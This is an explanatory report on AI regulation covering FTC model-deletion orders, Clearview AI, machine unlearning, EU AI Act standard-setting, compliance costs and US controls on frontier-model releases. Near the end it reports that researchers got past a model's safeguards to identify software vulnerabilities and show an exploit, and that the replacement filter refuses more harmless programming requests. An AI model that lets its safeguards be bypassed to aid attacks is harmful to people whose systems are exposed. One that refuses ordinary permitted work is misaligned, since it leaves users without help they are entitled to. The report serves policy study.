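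The Rite Aid case extended the remedy because the FTC objected to how the company used the system, not only to where the data came from. The legal scholar Christina Lee, whose work Margot Kaminski reviews in Jotwell, compares such an order to a product recall. A recall removes a dangerous product from use even if its parts were obtained legally. However, a recall can begin with a warning or a repair, whereas the FTC's orders require destruction from the start.

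### Whether the agency still uses the remedy

The latest model deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists are against the location data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. They date from 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that Trump soon ordered federal agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI policy.

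The FTC has since moved away from the remedy without formally giving it up. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match that same day required no deletion and no payment. Disney paid $10 million in a children's privacy case and did not have to delete data either.

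Existing FTC orders may not be permanent. The agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, although that order did not concern deleting a model. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reads the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair. The decision gives a company that agreed in 2021 to 20 years of supervision some reason to ask for release.

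### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, copied photographs of faces from social networks, news sites and other public web pages without asking anyone. Its software converts each face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that describes its features. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software looks for similar faceprints and returns the matching photos with links to where they appeared. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said the collection held more than 30 billion photos.

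Clearview can't identify a stranger without its stored photos and faceprints, so an order to delete the data would destroy much of the product's value even if the company kept its recognition model. European regulators issued several such orders under the GDPR.

| Authority | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
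| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

The EU fines come to €95.7 million, including the extra French penalty but not the possible Dutch one. Clearview had no office in the EU and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. The French authority gave it two months to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it already had, and received no proof that it had done either. By October 2025, when noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, there was no public sign that Clearview had paid any of the EU fines or carried out the deletion orders.

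Clearview also argued that it could not tell from a photograph whether somebody lived in France. This does make it hard to delete data country by country, but Clearview created the problem by collecting people's pictures without recording where they lived. A person who wants their pictures deleted may have to send the company another one so that it can find the rest.

#### The British litigation

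Clearview did appeal in Britain, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the fine and the deletion order, although it accepted that Clearview's service was related to monitoring people's behaviour. Clearview's customers by then were foreign police and security bodies, and the tribunal reasoned that data protection law did not cover the activities of foreign states or the company's work for them.

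The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 7 October 2025. It held that having foreign governments as customers did not exempt a private company from the law, and that copying and indexing photos for such customers could itself count as monitoring. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections. More than three years after the fine, the regulator had established its authority to act but had not collected any money.

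#### A stake for the people in the photos

American claimants had more leverage because their courts could act against Clearview's business. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect faceprints and lets individuals sue. In a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union in May 2022, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies across the country, and to stop serving Illinois police for five years.

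A separate class action against Clearview led to a larger financial settlement but did not require more deletion. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered the claimants 23% of the company, a stake worth $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation of $225 million. The claimants would be paid if Clearview was sold or went public, or a court-appointed administrator could instead claim 17% of its revenue over a limited period. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement in March 2025.

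Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had objected to the settlement, partly because it did little to stop the conduct that people had sued over. The claimants gained a financial stake in Clearview, but the company still holds the data and decides how to use it. If Clearview doubles in value by selling more searches of the claimants' faces, the value of their stake doubles too.

### Small companies, large models

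The FTC's main privacy settlements suggest that large companies have kept their models more often than small ones.

| Company | Year | Payment | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2019 | $5 billion | Kept |
| Google (YouTube) | 2019 | $170 million | Kept |
| Everalbum | 2021 | None | Deleted |
| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | $1.5 million | Deletion ordered |
| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | $25 million | Kept |
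| Ring | 2023 | $5.8 million | Deletion ordered unless technically infeasible |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | None | Deletion ordered |

The Facebook and Google settlements came a few months before the FTC first used the remedy, so they are weak evidence of favouritism. The Alexa case is a better comparison. The FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings to improve its speech recognition and of misleading parents about deleting them. The order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to train or improve models in future, but did not require it to delete models it had already built. However, Amazon also owns Ring, which had to delete models in the same year. Rite Aid was a large company too, but it was already bankrupt, and the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval, as Murphy notes in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*.

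None of these orders required a company to destroy a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra about $191 million, and both models are now old. The Gemini Ultra estimate is not much less than Clearview's entire valuation in 2024.

Cost alone does not make deletion unfair, since a rich company can break the law as badly as a poor one. Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a single unlawful file requires deleting the whole model. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that, and their proportional share of the model's $78 million training cost would be about $7. If using them had been illegal, the rule would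 still have required deleting the whole model.

The unlawful data's share of the training tokens is only a rough measure of its value. A few thousand medical records might give a model a skill that billions of ordinary web pages could not. Wilf-Townsend therefore wants courts to consider how much the unlawful data contributed, how culpable the company was, who the deletion would hurt and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski replies that this would bring back the difficult valuations that model deletion was supposed to avoid. Both points seem right, and a court could reduce the problem by asking for an estimate only when the unlawful data is a small part of the training data.

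Deleting a general-purpose model also does more harm to other people. When Everalbum deleted its face-recognition models, the loss fell mainly on Everalbum and its business customers. If a court ordered a large developer to delete its main model, a hospital that used it to summarise patient records would lose the service too, though it had done nothing wrong. If the developer had already released the model for anyone to download, recalling it would be almost impossible. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows how the FTC would treat a company that had released a model it was supposed to delete.

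Large developers are also more likely to fight a deletion order in court. Everalbum waived its right to challenge its order, and no court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025. A judge would probably weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest, a test that favours a company whose model millions of people use.

Private claimants have started to ask for the remedy anyway. The New York Times wants a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. In another copyright case, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but not its models. The judge had already held that training on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so the authors conceded less than it may appear by letting Anthropic keep its models.

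### Removing particular data from a model

A less destructive order would require the developer to remove only the influence of the unlawful data. This is difficult because each training document slightly changes a great many of the model's weights, and millions of other documents change the same weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, argues that deleting the source files after training therefore leaves the developer with much of the benefit.

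The reliable way to remove a record's influence from a model is to train the model again from the beginning without that record. A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the data into ten parts and training a separate model on each, so that only the model trained on the deleted record has to be retrained. But ten models that have each seen a tenth of the data usually perform worse than one that has seen all of it, and the developer must divide the data before training starts.

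Researchers have also developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted material. It is hard to tell whether the information is gone or the model just no longer outputs it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang and colleagues, tested this by rounding the weights of models after unlearning, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. After rounding to four bits, the figure rose to 83%.

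For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5, so the change disappears and the old behaviour can return. A regulator that tested only the full-precision model would have approved it too early.

Even completely removing the letter might not protect the woman, because other people's data could still reveal her illness. A filter that blocks answers about her may protect her better in practice. But the filter does little to reduce the developer's advantage over rivals, because the model's general abilities stay the same.

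European regulators have suggested that they could order a company to erase a whole dataset or even a model, NALSAR Tech Law Forum reports, but the GDPR's right to erasure was not designed for machine learning. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that the GDPR does not specify how far a deletion must reach. French regulators fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts while keeping the data behind them. For an ordinary database, the fine establishes that the records themselves must be deleted, which an inspector can check.

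### Does the threat of deletion deter other companies?

FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that companies should learn from these orders that illegal data collection is "not worth it". Whether it is worth it depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose unlawful data would add $10 million to a model's value and the chance of being caught is one in five. A penalty that only takes back the $10 million would cost the company $2 million on average, so breaking the law would still pay. Losing an entire model worth $100 million would cost it $20 million on average, which is more than the data would add.

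The all-or-nothing rule that Wilf-Townsend considers unfair therefore also makes the threat effective when enforcement is rare. A proportionate order would need an added fine to deter just as effectively. The FTC could not impose a fine in the Everalbum case, because the law generally did not allow it to seek penalties for a first deception of this kind.

Evidence that the threat has changed companies' behaviour is mostly indirect. Law firms noticed the threat, and Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) advised companies to make sure they were not developing algorithms with illegally collected data. This advice shows that some companies heard about the risk, but not that they collected less data.

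From May 2018, Everalbum let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU choose whether to turn on face recognition, but gave other users no choice. Chopra attributed its greater care in the three states to their laws on biometric data. So a company willing to mislead most of its customers behaved better where a specific law applied, before the FTC had ordered anyone to delete a model.

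## The EU AI Act and the private bodies that write its standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets conditions that companies must meet before they sell certain AI systems in Europe, whereas an order to delete a model comes after a company has built it, and often after the model has harmed someone. Legislators wrote the Act's conditions in general terms and left most of the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations. Employees of companies that the Act regulates sit on the committee that drafts the standards.

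### The Act's tiers and duties

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour. Makers and users of chatbots and deepfakes mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial images. Makers of low-risk systems, such as spam filters, have almost no new rules to follow. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of their training data.

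Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts these at 10 to 15% of all AI. Some are parts of products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes the Act lists, including hiring, marking exams, policing, border control and credit scoring.

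The company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name is the provider. It must manage the system's risks, check the training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It then assesses whether it has met these requirements, signs a declaration that it has, and adds the CE mark.

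For nearly all the listed purposes, the provider carries out this assessment alone. Face recognition and other biometric systems are the main exception, since their providers can avoid an independent inspection only by following official standards. Medical devices and similar products keep their existing procedures, which often involve an outside inspector. Self-assessment saves money, above all for small companies, but it means no outsider examines a credit-scoring system before a bank starts using it.

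### How a duty becomes a set of instructions

Suppose a small company sells banks a system that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Article 10 of the Act requires the company to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate" measures against any it finds. The data must also be "sufficiently representative". An engineer who reads this doesn't know how many loans to women the data must include to be representative, or how large a difference between men and women counts as bias.

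The European Commission passes such questions to the standards organisations in a formal request. Its first request on AI, in May 2023, covered ten subjects. On data, it asked for procedures to detect and address bias, including discrimination through proxies (details such as part-time work that reveal something about a person's sex). The Commission replaced this request in 2025 with one that matched the Act's final text.

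CEN and CENELEC gave the job to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021. Its working groups draft the text and try to reach consensus. One draft covers dataset quality and another covers managing bias. The national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, then put each draft out for public comment and vote on it.

The finished text goes back to the Commission, which checks that it covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect as a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it receives a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers.

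A provider may prove compliance without using the standard. A company with twelve employees would then have to pay lawyers and engineers to defend its own reading of "sufficiently representative", while a competitor follows the published instructions. Most companies will probably use the standard, so the people who draft it decide much of what the law requires.

### How a system can pass and still discriminate

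In a hypothetical case, the bias standard tells the company to check its data for errors and gaps, choose and justify a measure of bias, run the test, and record the result. The company tests whether approved men and approved women repay equally often. Its system has learned to give lower scores to applicants with part-time work or career breaks, which are more common among women. The table shows invented results for 2,000 applicants.

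| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Approved | 700 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 665 | 475 |
| Share of approved applicants who repaid | 95% | 95% |
| Share of reliable applicants refused | 17% | 41% |

The system passes because 95% of approved applicants repay in both groups. Yet among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 41% of women and only 17% of men. The company may not be able to calculate these refusal rates, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A dataset of past loans can represent the bank's applicants badly even when it represents its borrowers very well.

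Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can "tick all the boxes", comply with the law and still cause harm. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, agreed that standards bodies tend to prescribe processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

A better standard could catch this case by requiring the company to compare approval rates as well, which would show 70% for men and 50% for women, and to explain the gap. But someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and statisticians have no special authority to decide that. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters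 that engineers had a stronger claim to decide, such as whether a toy catches fire.

The presumption of conformity does not exempt the bank from EU discrimination law, and a national authority can demand changes to a system that meets every requirement of the Act but still puts people's rights at risk. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the records a provider has to keep. This could help the loan applicant who knows only about her own refusal, since an equality body might see a pattern across many refusals. But somebody must first suspect a problem, and the company's own records would show that the system passed its test.

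### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct also commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others when they use information from meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people described as members, by themselves or by others, and found 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
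|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the list. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American ones. American companies had roughly as many people on the list as civil society did.

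The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and none of the 57 missing people worked for companies or consultancies, the corporate share would fall to 39%. If all of them did, it would rise to 68%. The group saw no reason to expect bias in what people report about themselves, but a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee.

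A later survey seems to contradict the count. The committee's group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. In February 2026, the European Commission cited the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry still had the majority.

Both results could be correct. Without the consultancies, corporations account for only 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. The difference depends largely on whether self-employed consultants count as independent. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them, so outsiders cannot tell which description is fairer.

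#### Why a head count can mislead

Who does the work and who votes matter more than the number of seats. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. Companies that already have an internal policy on a subject can offer it as a first draft, which others then have to argue against.

Votes belong to national delegations. A multinational can join the standards body of each country where it has an office, while a small company in Germany has only one route, through DIN. Another anonymous expert remembered that people from seven countries who voiced much the same opinion turned out to "have the same line manager". People working for Microsoft regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but has some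 freedom in how forcefully to do so.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They take part in the discussions but have no vote. Their grants average €1.65 million a year for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers. This money has to cover standards of every kind, from machinery to cosmetics. A trade unionist described reading the drafts, collecting comments and attending the meetings as a full-time job.

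These groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) lists consumer, union and small-business representatives among about 200 registered participants at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen.

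The committee's membership is therefore good evidence that large companies have better access than others, but it does little to show that they have captured the standards themselves. To show capture, critics would need to identify a rule in a finished standard that favours those companies at the public's expense.

### The Commission's defence

The Commission's two main arguments are that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires people who build AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. These arguments are hard to dispute on questions such as how to test a model's accuracy, but less convincing on how many reliable female borrowers a bank may turn away.

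The Commission also points out that it reviews every standard before citing it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Seven officials are registered as non-voting observers on the committee. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has staff on JTC 21, to review earlier standards, but it decided to assess the AI standards itself.

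Large American companies pressed for the use of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but on review the Commission ruled it unsuitable because it deals mainly with risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety or rights. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

But the review is limited, because the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law and followed the proper procedure. The Commission uses a checklist to assess whether the requirements are clear, whether others can reproduce the tests, and whether the text fits the legislation. The invented bias test above might well meet all three criteria. The European Parliament and member states can object after publication, but by then companies will have begun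 to rely on the standard.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these demands on similar rules that the Commission's own expert groups already follow.

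The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's highest court. In 2016 the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to such standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. The campaigners concluded from these cases that the drafting should be open too.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Commission answered in February that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so minutes and agendas are not law. It also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It added that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

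That last point answers only part of the complaint, because a committee can let employees of AI companies take part and still publish their employers' names. The Commission, which monitors the process for undue influence, also disclosed that it could see on the standards bodies' platform which national body had appointed each expert, but not who employed them.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

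The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would meaningfully review the substance of their work, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

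The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of failing in its administrative duties. The inquiry concerned how the Commission supervises the process, so it does not settle whether the standards will protect people. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. The committee can keep withholding the names of its members' employers unless the Commission persuades it to stop or legislators change the law.

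### Standards that public officials would write

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not protect fundamental rights well enough. Officials would draft these rules in consultation with outside experts and submit them to a committee of the member states. A provider that followed the specifications would receive the same presumption of conformity.

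For the bias duty, this would mean that people who answer to elected governments decide what gap between men and women is acceptable. Their documents would fall under the EU's rules on public access, and no company would have a vote. Companies would still lobby, as Google did during the Commission's consultation on search data, but the public would know who had approved the result.

However, the Commission has fewer engineers than the industry. A dozen officials may be enough to review a set of drafts, but writing them would take more people or outside contractors, who could have their own conflicts of interest. Common specifications are also meant to be temporary, because the Commission has to withdraw them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

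In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power. It was instead considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance can explain the law, but following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

The Commission proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting in October. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that it would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Other standards organisations could contribute, and smaller companies would get more say. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology.

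Admitting more organisations could widen participation or narrow it, depending largely on the conditions for admission. The Commission left ETSI, Europe's third official standards body, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI.

### What compliance might cost

Opponents of the Act have often cited a cost of €400,000 for a small company, while the Commission has cited €6,000 to €7,000 per system. Both figures go back to one study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared for the Commission in 2021. They estimated the work each duty would require for a typical AI system costing €170,000 to develop.

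| Duty | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost. The Commission's impact assessment gave a much lower figure, partly because it left out work that careful developers would do anyway. It added €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

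In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 figure came from the study's estimate that a new quality management system would cost up to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

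CEPS researchers replied two months later that the think tank had misused their numbers. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up about a tenth of the market, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Many companies, such as makers of medical devices, already have a quality management system and would only need to adapt it.

CEPS had the stronger argument about the total cost for Europe. An individual company could face a €400,000 bill, but only if it starts from nothing and its costs are at the top of the range. Such companies exist, and many are start-ups. If our credit-scoring company had a turnover of €10 million, €400,000 would be 4% of it, compared with 0.0008% for a company with the same system and a turnover of €50 billion.

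The costs per system also favour companies with more customers. A provider that sells one scoring system to two banks has to recover about €15,000 from each, while one that sells the same system to 200 banks has to recover about €150 from each. Compliance costs therefore seem to favour incumbents, but the size of the effect is much less certain. All these figures are forecasts from 2021, based on the first draft of the Act, and they could not account for the standards, which will determine how much testing and paperwork a provider needs.

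### Relief for smaller companies

The Act includes measures to reduce this disadvantage. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical records, pay lower fees for outside assessments, and get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under an authority's supervision. The smallest companies can also use a simpler quality management system.

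The fines also depend on company size. A large company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. This corrects a feature of the GDPR, under which the same company could in theory be fined four times its turnover.

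The 2026 amendments extended much of this relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees. But a company with twelve employees still has to do basic work such as examining its data for bias, and a simplified form does not specify which measure to use. It needs a standard for that, ideally one that is short, clear and free.

### The delay and who gains from it

The Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to finish. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to catch up. A draft could go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, without the usual second vote, and small groups of experts would complete the most delayed texts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. These shortcuts save months, but they remove one opportunity to object and concentrate the drafting among fewer people.

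CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" at the Copenhagen meeting that November. The quality management standard was among those moving forward, while others were at earlier stages. In February, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that the work had sped up significantly since December. The Commission confirmed the same month that the Official Journal had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act.

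Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing them until the standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case that took too long. Legislators instead chose fixed dates. Duties for the listed purposes, such as credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of June.

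Fixed dates were the better choice. Under the original proposal, a company that disliked the law could have postponed it, up to the deadline, by prolonging the committee's arguments. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees already suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and a committee turning fundamental rights into technical tests for the first time might have been late anyway.

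Small providers have the strongest case for the delay. Without standards, our credit-scoring company would have had to interpret Article 10 itself in August 2026 and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. Google or Microsoft could have paid lawyers to do this, and their employees on JTC 21 had seen the drafts. The extra time reduces that advantage only if the standards arrive well before the new dates, since a company that gets the bias standard in November 2027 gains very little from the delay.

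Providers already on the market also gain, whatever their size. The Act generally covers a high-risk system sold before the starting date only if the provider later significantly changes its design. A scoring system that reaches the market in November 2027 can therefore remain outside the rules as long as its design stays much the same, while a competitor that arrives a month later has to meet all of them. Postponing the start gave established providers 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption.

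The delay does the most harm to the people these systems assess. If a bank refuses a woman a loan in 2027, she can still sue under discrimination law, but the AI system's provider may not yet have to check its data for bias or keep the records that would help her prove discrimination.

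## Government control over the release of frontier models in the United States

The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems approve their own products. In the United States, federal officials began in 2026 to influence when companies could release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They did so without a licensing law. Congress is now considering bills that would create a licensing system or something close to it, and the affected companies are trying to shape the result.

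### How approval before release can protect incumbents

Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons requires specialists, and hiring them costs about the same no matter how many customers the model will have. Like other fixed compliance costs, this expense burdens small companies most.

Delay also hurts small companies more, even if everyone waits equally long, because a large company can keep selling its previous model. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has only one product earns nothing while it waits. The wait can also grow. If five companies each submitted three models a year to an agency that could review 12, the backlog would grow by three models a year, and a newcomer that joined the queue after a year would wait an extra three months.

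Officials have to decide which models are dangerous and which to review first, and companies that know those officials can argue their case early. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House invited some companies to meetings about its plan for reviewing models and did not inform the rest. Nvidia's staff took part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before.

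Requiring approval before release is hardest on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If a company runs its model on its own servers, a regulator can approve the model and monitor it, because the company can add a filter later if someone finds a problem. The regulator can't rely on later fixes to an open model, so it has good reason to refuse approval. That would hurt many small companies that build products on open models but don't train large models.

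### Rules that bind only the largest developers

The usual reply to the concern that regulation entrenches large AI companies is that lawmakers can exempt smaller ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, does this with two thresholds. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the second threshold, revenue, is used only to define "large frontier developers", which are covered developers with more than $500 million a year. They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

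The first threshold covers few companies, by a rough estimate of what it costs to reach. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with twelve employees that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals is far below the threshold.

Fixed thresholds go out of date, however. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training run will cost $35 million in four years, and the law will cover much smaller companies unless someone updates it. Developers may also learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. Anthropic called the threshold acceptable when it endorsed SB 53, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Its own proposal for a federal law used a threshold ten times lower (Quartz, 2026). Under a revenue test, a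 start-up with billions in funding but no sales avoids the heavier duties, which helps competition but is a problem if its model is dangerous.

Thresholds that limit a rule to the largest developers address the objection about cost quite well. They help companies that depend on open models less, because the rule can still lead one of those developers to stop releasing its weights.

### The executive order and the withdrawal of two models

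President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which officials help choose. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

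A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

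The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine security work, a conclusion the company had an obvious interest in reaching. It reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

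The government did not publish its order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act allows the Commerce Department to inform a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. It had never used one so broadly, and nobody outside the government knew why it had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February.

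Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Officials let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July.

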